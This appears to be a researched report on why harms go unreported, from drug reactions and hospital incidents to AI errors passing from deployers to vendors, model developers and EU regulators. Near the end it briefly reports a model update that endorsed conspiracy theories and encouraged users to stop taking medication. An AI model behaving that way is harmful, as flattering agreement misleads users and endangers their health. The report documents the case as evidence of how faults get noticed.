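Patients in many countries can report adverse drug reactions themselves instead of relying on a busy doctor. But they sent only about 9% of all reports in 2014, according to *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023). The review found only 13 studies of patients' reasons for not reporting, and those reasons resemble the ones professionals give. Ignorance appeared in ten studies, complacency in six and lethargy in six. Some patients thought reporting was their doctor's responsibility.

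In three of the studies, people with more education were more likely to report. Individual studies also linked reporting to higher income and to living in a city. Direct reporting by the public may therefore be least useful for the main users of social services.

Poorer health systems share most of these problems, and shortages of basic equipment add to them. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 studies from high-income countries with 26 from low- and middle-income ones. Every study found gaps in knowledge or training. Fear of blame or legal trouble came up in 72.2% of the high-income studies and 65.4% of the others, so a richer health system doesn't seem to make people less afraid. The clearest difference was in lack of access to forms, reporting tools or a working internet connection,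 which was a barrier in 61.5% of the studies from poorer countries and 27.8% of those from richer ones.

*Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that an average of 84% of health professionals considered reporting part of their duty, while 34% did not know how to do it. In the nine studies that covered the question, between 58.5% and 93.6% also agreed that one should be sure the drug was responsible before reporting. Reporting schemes require only a suspicion because a single doctor can seldom be sure, and professionals who wait for proof will report very little.

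A study of one Ghanaian municipality shows how an organisation can fail to pass on reports that its staff have already written. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, searched five years of records in Ho, which has about 220,000 people. They found about 1,230 reports of suspected reactions, of which 36 (3%) had reached the national centre. Nearly all the others (1,188) had stopped at the municipal health office and came from public health campaigns that the office ran, such as deworming in schools. The researchers thought the office would have forwarded them if its staff had known the national system better.

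The Ghanaian rate is almost the same as Hazell and Shakir's, but Buabeng and colleagues counted only reactions that had been written down, not those that staff had missed or ignored. Many of the lost reports probably described mild and expected effects of deworming tablets, so their loss may have done little damage. Ghana's national system was still useful despite low reporting. Reports and other information from around the country revealed widespread abuse of cough syrups containing codeine, and the regulator withdrew the syrups' authorisation. None of Ho's reports contributed directly to that discovery.

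In Ho, reporting varied with the type of facility. All 36 reports came from 4 of the municipality's 35 health facilities, and all four were in the busiest class, which consisted of hospitals. Some of the smaller clinics had only one copy of the reporting form.

Very little of the research on why harms go unreported comes from places like those clinics. Only 2 of the 44 studies that Ishaqui and colleagues reviewed took place solely in community or primary care. In the review by García-Abeijon and colleagues, 6.2% of the studies did.

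### Harm inside hospitals

Hospitals have incident systems for every kind of harm, including falls, infections and botched operations. The inspector general's office of the US health department, HHS OIG, has twice tested which harms these systems record. Its reviewers read the medical records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and identified the harms. They then asked the hospitals whether they knew of these harms.

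*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of the harms it examined. Hospital administrators said that staff had not regarded 61% of all the harms as reportable. The other 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

Hospitals did better in the second test, which covered 266 harms to patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) found that they had missed about half. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49% of the harms and that inspectors could not tell for another 16%, which leaves 94 harms, or 35%, that hospitals had definitely captured.

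Some of the improvement since 2012 is because the inspectors counted other kinds of surveillance as well as incident reports in the 2025 study. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the 94 captured harms, and systems that monitor patients in real time flagged 40%. A small clinic is unlikely to have either. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

Hospital staff often left events unrecorded because they did not consider them harm. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff gave this reason for 46% of the missed events, which they described as known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. Several hospitals required a record only if someone died or was seriously injured. Staff acknowledged that they should have recorded 8% of the missed events.

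Teaching hospitals, which have the most expertise, missed 62% of harms, compared with 46% at other hospitals. The inspectors suggested that this may be because teaching hospitals provide more complex care, where it is harder to tell a harm from an expected complication. Even so, the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations under-report simply because they lack resources.

Recording a harm internally rarely led to a report outside the hospital. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, checked the 94 captured harms against the reporting rules of the states and of CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals had to report 15 and reported 5. They also voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79, not counting reports to confidential safety bodies, which the inspectors could not see. One of the unreported events was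 a death that reviewers linked to a five-day wait for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. The hospital could not say whether it had told the state.

Fifteen events are too few for a reliable national rate, but the explanations suggest confusion more than concealment. One hospital had not reported an infection because its staff believed the patient already had it on arrival, when it had developed more than three days after arrival. A small organisation deciding whether an AI error is a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act will face a harder question with less help.

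### General practice in England

English general practice seems to report far less than its share of incidents to the national system. *Publication of NHSE Patient Safety Strategy for Primary Care*, from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, states that 90% of NHS activity begins in primary care (general practice, pharmacies, dentists and opticians). Only 1% of the 2.2 million incidents reported nationally come from primary care.

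This is not an under-reporting rate. Most visits to a surgery carry less risk than an operation, so we shouldn't expect primary care to produce 90% of the incidents. NHS Resolution also mentions an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 safety incidents a year in primary care. This estimate probably covers only the worst cases, and minor harms and near misses would add to it. It closely matches the range that Avery and colleagues calculated from English general practice records for significant, avoidable harm. If it covered every incident, practices would seem to be reporting nearly all of them, since 1% of 2.2 million is 22,000.

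General practices piloting the NHS's framework for responding to safety incidents made good progress with recording them, according to Health Innovation Network's *GP PSIRF Year 2 Formative Evaluation Report* (2026). They used online forms and software they already had. But the pilot sites saw the national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, as a major barrier, because it was not relevant enough to primary care and required them to enter the same information twice.

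Hospitals supply most of what that service receives. It recorded 855,535 events between October and December 2025, according to NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)*. A large hospital can pay someone to connect its own incident software to the national service and check the entries. In a surgery, the practice manager is probably the one who types the incident in a second time, and gains nothing from doing so.

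### A surgical device that spread cancer

A power morcellator cuts tissue into small pieces so that a surgeon can remove it through a keyhole incision. Surgeons used it to remove fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb, or the womb itself. If the woman had an undetected cancer, the blades could spread it through her abdomen. In 2014 the FDA estimated that about 1 in 350 women who had surgery for fibroids had such a cancer.

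The FDA first cleared morcellators for sale in 1991. According to the US Government Accountability Office's 2017 study of the case, the agency did not receive a report of one spreading cancer until December 2013. Hospitals were legally required to report harm from devices for most of that period.

A surgeon who performed 50 of these operations a year would meet a hidden cancer about once in seven years. The morcellator would have worked as its maker intended, leaving no malfunction to notice, and the cancer itself would seem to explain the patient's illness. A different hospital might be treating her by the time the cancer returned. Many surgeons could therefore have seen such a case without suspecting the device.

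The FDA inspected 17 hospitals that it had linked to harm from morcellators or contaminated endoscopes. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, wrote in 2016 that some had not sent the required reports and that staff were often unaware of the rules or untrained in them. He did not think these hospitals were unusual. The FDA had chosen them because of known problems, so the inspections cannot give a national rate of non-reporting. The 17 included large teaching hospitals, which have far more staff than any small clinic.

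### Workplaces and schools

Evidence from workplaces fits better with the idea that small organisations report less. Since 2015, American employers have had to tell OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, within 24 hours about any work injury that leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. In *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016), David Michaels, who then led the agency, counted 10,388 reports in the first year. Figures from state compensation schemes for injured workers suggested that employers had failed to report at least half of severe injuries.

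Large employers had filed most of the reports, and Michaels believed that many small and medium-sized employers did not know about the rule. That is plausible, since a firm of eight people may go decades without an amputation and has no reason to learn the procedure in advance. But the count does not prove it, because large employers have more workers and so more injuries to report. A proper test would compare reports with compensation claims separately for each size of firm.

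For schools, the nearest evidence is on cyber attacks. In the British government's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 44% of primary schools said they had identified a breach or attack in the past 12 months, compared with 60% of secondary schools and 85% of further education colleges. Some of the gap is surely real, because a college has more accounts to attack than a village primary school, but a college is also more likely to employ someone who would notice an attack. The survey records only what institutions noticed, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

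### Whether size matters

The measurements differ too much to average. Some compare reports with an independent search for harms, while others have no independent count at all.

| Sector | Measured rate | Comparison standard | Effect of size or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 12 countries | Median of 94% of reactions unreported | Intensive searches for reactions | No significant difference between general practice and hospitals |
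| Medicines, four Swiss hospitals | About 18 reports a year for some 500 admissions | Diagnosis codes, then patients' records | Not tested |
| Medicines, Ho in Ghana | 97% of recorded reactions did not reach the national centre | Local written records | All reports came from four busy facilities |
| US hospitals, 2008 discharges | 86% of harms not captured internally | Inspectors' review of medical records | Not given |
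| US hospitals, 2018 discharges | 49% of harms not captured, 16% unclear | Inspectors' review of medical records | Teaching hospitals missed 62%, others 46% |
| Primary care, England | 1% of national incident reports | 90% of NHS activity begins there | Suggests that small sites report less, but gives no rate |
| Power morcellators, US | No rate; no report of spread cancer for about 22 years | Inspections of 17 hospitals | Large hospitals also failed to report |
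| Severe work injuries, US | Half or more unreported | Workers' compensation figures | Large employers filed most reports |
| Cyber attacks, UK education | 44% of primary and 60% of secondary schools identified one | None | Larger institutions identified more, and may suffer more |

An organisation's size alone does not predict how well it reports harms. Small sites did worse at reporting in Ghana and probably in American workplaces and English primary care, but Hazell and Shakir's review shows no sign of this, and America's teaching hospitals did worse than other hospitals. Where small sites did worse, they also tended to lack something specific, such as copies of the form, knowledge of the rule, or a system that suited their work. Large organisations can lack these too, as the morcellator inspections showed. Few organisations of any size have them for AI yet, so large councils may currently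 report AI harms little better than small schools do.

### What carries over to AI

The causes of under-reporting that carry over best to AI have little to do with medicine. A social worker has no more time for forms than a nurse, and an error she has already corrected will seem even less urgent to report than a rash. Fear probably deters reporting at least as much as it does in medicine, since a report can expose a missed check or an unapproved tool. Indifference may well be stronger, because someone who finds one odd sentence in a year has little reason to think it would interest anybody.

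American hospital staff did not report harms that they considered ordinary complications of treatment, just as people dismiss known side effects. Chatbot users may treat errors the same way. Chatbots carry warnings that they can make mistakes, so a teacher who finds an invented fact in a pupil's report may see it as normal behaviour rather than an incident. The warning is accurate and helps people to check the output, but it may also persuade them that there is nothing to report.

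Diffidence and insecurity are probably bigger obstacles to reporting AI harms than drug harms. A doctor who suspects a drug knows when the patient took it and at what dose, and can sometimes stop the drug to see if the symptoms go away. If most Ethiopian professionals want to be sure before they report a drug, a social worker who cannot even tell whether AI wrote a sentence in an old file has much more reason not to report.

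The greatest difference between reporting drug harms and AI harms is in what people can identify and where they can send a report. A drug's packet identifies the drug, the maker and usually the batch, and tablets from the same batch stay the same. The name of an AI product may not reveal which company's model it runs on, and the vendor can replace that model overnight. Medicine also has a national reporting form and an office set up to receive it. A school with a faulty lesson-planning tool may have neither, and even professionals with a national scheme in the drug studies often gave the lack of a form as a reason for not reporting.

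Doctors, nurses and pharmacists are taught that medicines have side effects, yet ignorance is still the most common of the reasons for not reporting that Inman listed nearly half a century ago. Teachers and council staff have also had no comparable training in AI faults. They probably don't recognise and report these faults any more reliably than doctors report drug reactions, although nobody has tested this.

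Harms from AI should in some respects be easier to report than harms from drugs. Clicking a feedback button takes a moment, while reporting a drug reaction takes eight minutes. The faulty text is itself evidence that a user can copy into an email, whereas a rash from a drug fades. A vendor can also see how people use its software, but a drug company can't see how patients take a tablet at home. If a tool has a good feedback button, users might report its obvious errors far more often than doctors report drug reactions, while subtler harms, such as consistently milder descriptions of women's needs, might go almost entirely unreported.

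For these reasons, 94% can serve at most as one assumption among several in a calculation for AI, not as an estimate. Calculating an under-reporting rate also requires a count of the harms that occurred. Drug researchers can get that count from medical records, which hospitals keep for years. For a note-taking tool, researchers would have to compare what people said during a visit with what went into the file before the vendor deleted the transcript.

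## From the deployer to the vendor and the model developer

If the social worker does email the vendor to report that its tool falsely recorded suicidal thoughts, her message joins a queue of requests about passwords and microphones, and helpdesk staff must decide what kind of problem it is. If the fault lies in the language model, the vendor must then decide whether to tell the model's developer.

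There appear to be no published figures on how often vendors pass such complaints on. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that even the relationships between companies in AI supply chains are rather poorly documented in the research. The best evidence comes from published contracts, a study of incidents at Microsoft and developers' accounts of their own monitoring. Any account of what happens on a small vendor's helpdesk is mostly inference.

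### How a helpdesk sorts the complaint

The helpdesk's quickest answer is that the social worker made a mistake, because the instructions told her to check every summary. The vendor may have been required to give that warning. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover companies that build products on its Claude models, require those companies to tell users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. The warning is sensible, but it also gives the helpdesk an easy reply to any complaint about an invented fact.

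Helpdesk staff may instead accept that the tool got it wrong and close the request as a known limitation, since language models invent things. This is often fair, but it doesn't take into account how often the error happens. If a tool used to invent a sentence in one of 5,000 summaries and now does so in one of 500, the vendor has a new fault, even though each error looks the same as before. Staff would notice the increase only if they counted the requests they had closed.

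An engineer will probably look for the cause only if somebody classes the sentence as a defect. Users cause some problems themselves. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft, which rents models such as OpenAI's GPT series to other companies. It attributes 14.1% of the severe incidents analysed to customers' incorrect use. When misuse led a model to return unexpected content, Microsoft's engineers would advise the customer to change its prompts. A note-taking vendor that complained about the false sentence might get the same advice, which would be right if the vendor's own instructions had caused the error.

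The incidents Microsoft rated least severe took the longest to resolve, because engineers often left low-impact problems open. A false sentence that somebody caught in time would rank low on almost any severity scale.

### Why a vendor may prefer to wait

If the vendor calls the sentence a defect, it has to spend engineering time on it and may have to warn other customers, some of whom will ask for their money back. The vendor can avoid all of this for now by waiting. A second complaint may never come, since most sites see a rare fault once or not at all, and the developer may meanwhile release a model that doesn't make the error.

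EU law may give vendors of high-risk systems another reason to wait. Their duty to report depends on their own judgment about whether the system caused the harm, so a vendor that doesn't investigate may never have to report. An authority could later decide that the vendor had ignored an obvious causal link, but it would have to hear of the case first.

Vendors also have good reasons to act. One that sells the same product to 85 councils could lose many contracts if social workers started telling each other that it produces made-up information. A sensible vendor will probably fix what it easily can, for instance by instructing the model not to mention risks that nobody raised in the conversation. That protects its own customers but removes its main reason to tell anyone else, and other products that run on the same model still have the fault.

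Chen and colleagues traced 21.5% of the severe incidents at Microsoft to bugs in code, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, because rolling back an update or making an improvised repair was faster.

### What a small vendor can find out

If the vendor still has the transcript, an engineer can first check whether it contains the false statement. If it does, the speech recognition probably introduced the error and the language model summarised the transcript faithfully.

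If the transcript is clean, the engineer can run it through the model many times, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. If the model adds the false sentence in 1 of 50 runs, 50 repeats would have a 64% chance of reproducing it, and 150 repeats would have a 95% chance. The engineer can also remove the vendor's instructions one by one. If the sentence stops appearing once "list any risks" is removed, that instruction contributed to it.

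Vendors and model developers need the transcript to investigate a complaint. The vendor that supplies Dumfries and Galloway Council deletes transcripts within 90 days, so if a complaint arrives after four months, an engineer cannot rerun the conversation.

Even a successful test locates the error without explaining why the model makes it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing further. Customers of AI services may be small firms without AI expertise, and they typically cannot inspect the model's workings or negotiate the contract. The developer may not know what its customers build or who uses it. Cobbe and colleagues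 conclude that in many cases nobody can reliably assess a system's risks, because nobody knows enough about both how it was made and how people use it.

Their argument is conceptual rather than based on measurements, but the note-taking tool fits it well. Other companies in the chain can make the vendor's position worse. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation can add its own prompts that change how the model behaves, often without deployers or users knowing. An engineer who removes the vendor's instructions may therefore leave another company's in place. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. For example, a request to list risks might be harmless with one model but produce made-up risks with another.

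The developer can also change the model that a vendor rents. Under its 2025 services agreement, OpenAI can update its services but must give notice if an update materially reduces what they can do. A new version that writes better summaries overall but invents slightly more details might not require notice. Vendors can often choose a fixed version of a model, which makes their tests repeatable until the developer retires that version.

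### Telling the model developer

A vendor that traces the fault to the model can tell the developer, but may have no duty to. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer must promptly report that someone has compromised or attacked its account, but feedback about the service is at the customer's "sole discretion". The customer must also answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about whether it follows the company's rules on use. OpenAI's *Business terms* likewise require prompt notice of unauthorised access. Neither notice requirement covers a false statement in a mother's file.

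Anthropic says in *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, its guidance for companies launching products, that it expects commercial customers to "hold us accountable when our safety features are failing", but a vendor can ignore this invitation.

Both developers also have reporting channels that bypass the vendor. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives an email address, and OpenAI's *Report Content* is a web form.

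| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How to report | Email, or a thumbs-down button where available | Web form, or a report from inside the product |
| What the company asks to hear about | Outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful | Possible policy violations and illegal content |
| Evidence requested | The policy specifies none | Links to the content where available, and any helpful details |
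| What business customers must report promptly | A compromised or attacked account | Unauthorised access to the account or services |

Anthropic's invitation is better suited to reporting the false sentence than OpenAI's form is. OpenAI's form suits users who have seen a policy violation, but a model that invents a sentence in an ordinary summary may not have broken any policy. A summary produced inside a vendor's product also usually has no public link.

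The social worker could in principle write to Anthropic herself, because its policy counts people who use products built on Claude as users. But she would have to know that the product runs on Claude, and she may have no way to find out. When AI contributes to advice or decisions in areas such as medicine or public benefits, Anthropic requires its customers to tell the person affected that AI was involved, but not which model. Internal summaries that don't recommend anything are exempt from this requirement.

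A vendor that does write to the developer has trouble supplying evidence. The most useful report would contain the transcript, the instructions and the summary. But the transcript describes a family's private life, and the vendor normally holds it on the council's behalf, so the vendor would probably need the council's agreement to share it with the developer. The vendor could write an artificial transcript to trigger the same error, but this takes more work and may not reproduce it.

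Reporting can also get the vendor into trouble. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations before anyone relies on them. If a vendor reports that its product harmed a patient, and it turns out that nobody reviewed the advice, Anthropic may suspend the vendor's access. The vendor would also have to defend Anthropic against third-party claims over the forbidden use. The rule protects patients, and a vendor that followed it has little to fear. But a vendor that isn't sure whether its customers followed it risks revealing a violation by reporting harm, much like the doctor with a personal ChatGPT account, who can't report harm without admitting to the use.

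Some vendors rent their model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and their complaints may go to that company before reaching the developer. Complaints from people also take more sorting than automatic alarms. At Microsoft, 14.3% of generative AI incidents reported by people had to move to another team, compared with about 9% of those detected by monitoring software. This is partly because automatic alarms often identify the service that failed, while customers can usually describe only what went wrong.

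### Contracts that discourage disclosure

A deployer that gets no useful answer from the vendor might want to warn others, but contracts have stopped people from doing so before. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reported that some electronic health record vendors' contracts discouraged customers from sharing information about safety problems, including screenshots. A doctor who found a confusing dose display might have been unable to show it to a colleague at another hospital with the same software. Some contracts also protected the vendor from liability for errors in its product.

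Congress acted against these restrictions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and a 2020 federal rule barred vendors of certified health-record software from restricting what customers said about safety, security or ease of use. Narrow exceptions let vendors set some conditions on screenshots. There appears to be no count of the safety reports that the old clauses prevented, so their history is better evidence that vendors write such terms than of how much harm the terms do. The rule covers only certified health software, so it does not apply to a school's marking tool or a council's note-taking tool.

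No comparable survey of AI contracts with schools or councils seems to exist. The main text of one public contract, Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, does not ban discussing faults. The contract covers American schools and teachers who use Claude directly, and it treats both what the school types in and Claude's answers as the school's own confidential information. A teacher who received a harmful answer could therefore show it to another school or a newspaper, as long as she protected her pupils' privacy.

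If Anthropic told the school what had caused the error, and a reasonable person would take that explanation to be confidential, the school could disclose it where the law required but could not volunteer it to a public incident database. The school could therefore report the error but perhaps not its cause. Its dispute with Anthropic would go to arbitration, which is normally private, and it could not join a class action.

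The contract also gives a school little financial reason to pursue a complaint. For most claims, it caps liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and it excludes indirect losses. Such caps are common in software contracts and help keep prices low, but a school with a serious complaint may have to spend more on a lawyer than it could recover.

Smaller vendors may set stricter or looser terms for schools and councils. Freedom of information law applies to English councils and state schools, which limits how much a contract can keep secret, but the person making a request still has to know what to ask for.

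### What developers can see for themselves

Developers might not need vendors to pass on complaints, because the developers' own servers handle every request. This argument is strong for the note-taking tool. The developer's model receives the transcript and returns the summary, so the developer has, at least briefly, both texts it would need to spot an invented sentence. It also has them for every council and vendor that uses the model.

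Privacy is one obstacle, and the number of conversations is another. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to deal with both. Clio works in four main steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, while ordinary software records others, such as its length.
2. Clio turns the descriptions of topics into lists of numbers and groups those that lie close together.
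3. A language model gives each group a title and a summary, leaving out private details.
4. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories down to narrow ones, which an analyst can browse.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system also discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is not a major obstacle.

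Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety work. According to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorised staff can trace this version's results back to individual accounts. It has found patterns that no single user could have reported. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

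That was misuse by customers, which is a different problem from a model that misinforms them. The other published safety examples concern forbidden uses, new risks around product launches and elections, and mistakes by the company's content filters. Clio would probably group the social worker's request with other summaries of home visits and not flag it. An analyst could perhaps have it check each summary for claims missing from the transcript, since a model can extract many kinds of features from a conversation. Tamkin and colleagues don't report trying this.

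Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. They argue that developers need both a collection of all conversations, which shows how people use a model, and individual reports, which show when someone thought the model had gone wrong.

### Where usage data runs out

Many of the conversations that matter to a small deployer never enter the analysis. Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business customers from their published results, including every vendor that uses Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets other software use the model. The version used for safety covers only some of that traffic and skips some accounts, including trusted organisations with "Zero Retention" agreements. A vendor that handles families' records has good reason to want such an agreement, so the developer could be least likely to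 see errors from the vendors most careful about privacy.

A developer also can't easily see who is behind traffic that arrives through a vendor. Eighty-five councils that use one product may look to the developer like one customer with one account. If the research version did include such traffic, its minimum group sizes could remove a pattern that involved hundreds of social workers. The developer can see even less when the traffic also passes through a cloud company. Under Anthropic's *Vertex Commercial Terms* (2024), which governed the use of Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic received data such as the volume of use but not the customers' text.

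When a vendor or council runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer learns about problems only if someone reports them. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, which Rickman tested for gender bias, are both open-weight models. The vendor does at least have a copy that nobody else can change, and it can test that copy as often as it likes.

Some harm also happens after the text leaves the chat. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a fundamental limit of Clio, which analyses conversations but not what people do with them afterwards. The developer can't see whether the social worker deleted the false sentence or a judge read it. If the speech recognition misheard the mother, the developer can't see that error either, because the summary matches the transcript.

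The vendor may be better able to spot problems, since its software can record how users edit each draft. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that collects staff comments on an AI note-taking tool, along with the tool's text and the edits made to it, and sends feedback to the company that makes the tool. If hundreds of social workers delete sentences about risk, something is probably wrong. A single deletion is much weaker evidence, because people also cut sentences that are true but irrelevant.

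Rare errors are hard to find even when the developer has all the text. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, however serious, and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent. A developer that finds no problems in its usage data therefore has some evidence about common faults but little about one that appears once in several thousand summaries.

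### The incidents that monitoring missed

Microsoft's records give some idea of how much automated monitoring can miss. Chen and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in the company's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, and found that people raised 38.3% of incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite. In Microsoft's other cloud services, the share was 13.7%. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the immaturity of the generative AI services. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

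Most of these service incidents had nothing to do with what a model wrote. Among the severe ones, 49.8% involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments, such as a customised model that didn't become available on time. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, a category that includes poor answers and faulty content filters. Users often found these incidents, which suggests that monitors were worst at detecting the kind of problem a social worker would report. But the study doesn't give a separate figure for how often this happened.

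The "people" in the 38.3% include Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so the share that came from outside the company is smaller. The database also contains only incidents that somebody or something detected, so it leaves out, for example, a sentence that a model invented and nobody noticed. The figure therefore can't show what share of all errors people report, and it shouldn't be compared with the under-reporting rates for medicines.

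The study suggests that reports from people are worth a developer's time. About 6.6% of the generative AI incidents that people raised were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors. Both figures are nearly three years old, and monitoring has probably improved since.

Users' complaints sometimes reach a developer without going through a vendor or a form. Dai and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users posted examples of the new version endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Its own tests had not caught the problem in advance, and it noticed because so many people complained about the same thing.

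That fault affected users everywhere and produced screenshots funny or alarming enough to share. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious faults affect only a small group or don't make a good post. Both are true of the invented sentence about the mother, and the social worker could not lawfully post it because it is in a confidential file.

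## What regulators and public incident databases receive

A report of harm that leaves the council or the vendor can go to a public authority, and if a journalist takes an interest, it may also end up in one of the public databases that researchers use to study AI failures. The EU's AI authorities have received little so far, since the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027. The best evidence of what an authority learns from reports is therefore American data on medical devices, because manufacturers in the US have long had to report harm from devices that contain AI.

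### Which authorities exist

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the two kinds of authority that the AI Act requires: a market surveillance authority, which receives incident reports, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test products. Nine of the 27 countries had named both, according to a count dated 17 June 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. The remaining six had none of these.

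The count was already slightly out of date for Germany, where the law had passed by 12 June, according to ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). Germany's network regulator took up its role as the main AI authority in late July, according to the press release *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026).

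Denmark is harder to classify. The institute counts it among the nine because a 2025 law named three authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that in August the responsible ministry was still working out who would supervise the Act's new transparency rules, because a bill on supervision had lapsed with the March election. Both could be right if the 2025 law covers only part of the Act. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

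About ten countries had the basic structure in place by August 2026. There appears to be no later count, but the total has probably risen, because Poland's lower house passed its bill in June.

The EU AI Act requires national authorities to have adequate money, people and technical skills, but there appear to be no published figures on how many of their staff work on AI. The nearest figure is for the European Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that staffing and budget limits have hampered enforcement, and that the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. The AI Office mainly supervises general-purpose models, so those 40 people would not normally handle a school's report about its marking software.

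### Finding the right office

A school that wants to report a harm first has to find out where to send the report. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists national contact points, but in spring 2026 it had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those were still awaiting a final national decision. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also counted eight in March. Finland's entry was blank, although a Finnish law had named the country's contact point from 1 January. The entries for Hungary, Malta and Denmark were also blank, although the Future of Life Institute counts these countries as having authorities.

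According to the Commission's page, any person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has infringed the AI Act. This process isn't designed for reporting harm. A council whose note-taking tool invents a sentence may have no such grounds, because the tool probably isn't high-risk. There appears to be no published form for deployers to report a serious incident, and the Commission's template for incident reports was still a draft in July.

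When a report does reach a market surveillance authority, the authority can demand the vendor's documents, data sets and source code, which a council could never obtain. It can order corrections and impose fines. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. All 27 EU countries have named such bodies, from one in Hungary to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

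However, Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to publish the reports. A school in Lisbon may therefore never learn that a school in Lyon reported the same fault a month earlier.

### One case, several regulators

Countries have divided the work in very different ways. Cyprus gave everything to its communications commissioner. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and a Dutch bill proposes ten. The law firm CMS's article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* probably reaches its much larger number by including the many existing regulators of individual products. Responsibility is so fragmented that researchers have built a database to map it, described in ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*

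There are good reasons to divide the work. A medical device regulator already understands devices, and a new AI agency would take years to learn. But one fault can then become several separate cases. Suppose a school's marking software gives dyslexic pupils lower marks than their work deserves. Going by what these bodies generally do, they would probably divide the case like this:

| Body | Why it might take the case | What it would probably leave to others |
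|---|---|---|
| AI market surveillance authority | The software is high-risk and may not meet the Act's requirements | Correcting one pupil's mark |
| Data protection authority | The mark is personal data, and a machine may have decided it without proper human involvement | Whether the vendor may go on selling the software |
| Equality body | The lower marks may be disability discrimination | Faults that affect all pupils alike |
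| Education ministry or exam board | The mark may be invalid | The vendor's other customers |
| Medical device regulator | No reason, unless the vendor also sells the software to diagnose dyslexia | Nearly everything |

A parent would most likely go to the exam board, because it can change the mark. If it does, the parent has no reason to complain to anyone else, and the AI authority may never hear about software that is still marking other dyslexic pupils' work. The division would be much the same in England, except that there is no AI authority.

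EU authorities may later find it easier to connect such cases. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies, must assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it and send the results to the market surveillance authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on an assessment template, which will become an automated online tool. If the assessments name the product, an authority that hears from one school could look up others with the same software and ask them about it, though nothing in the template obliges it to do so.

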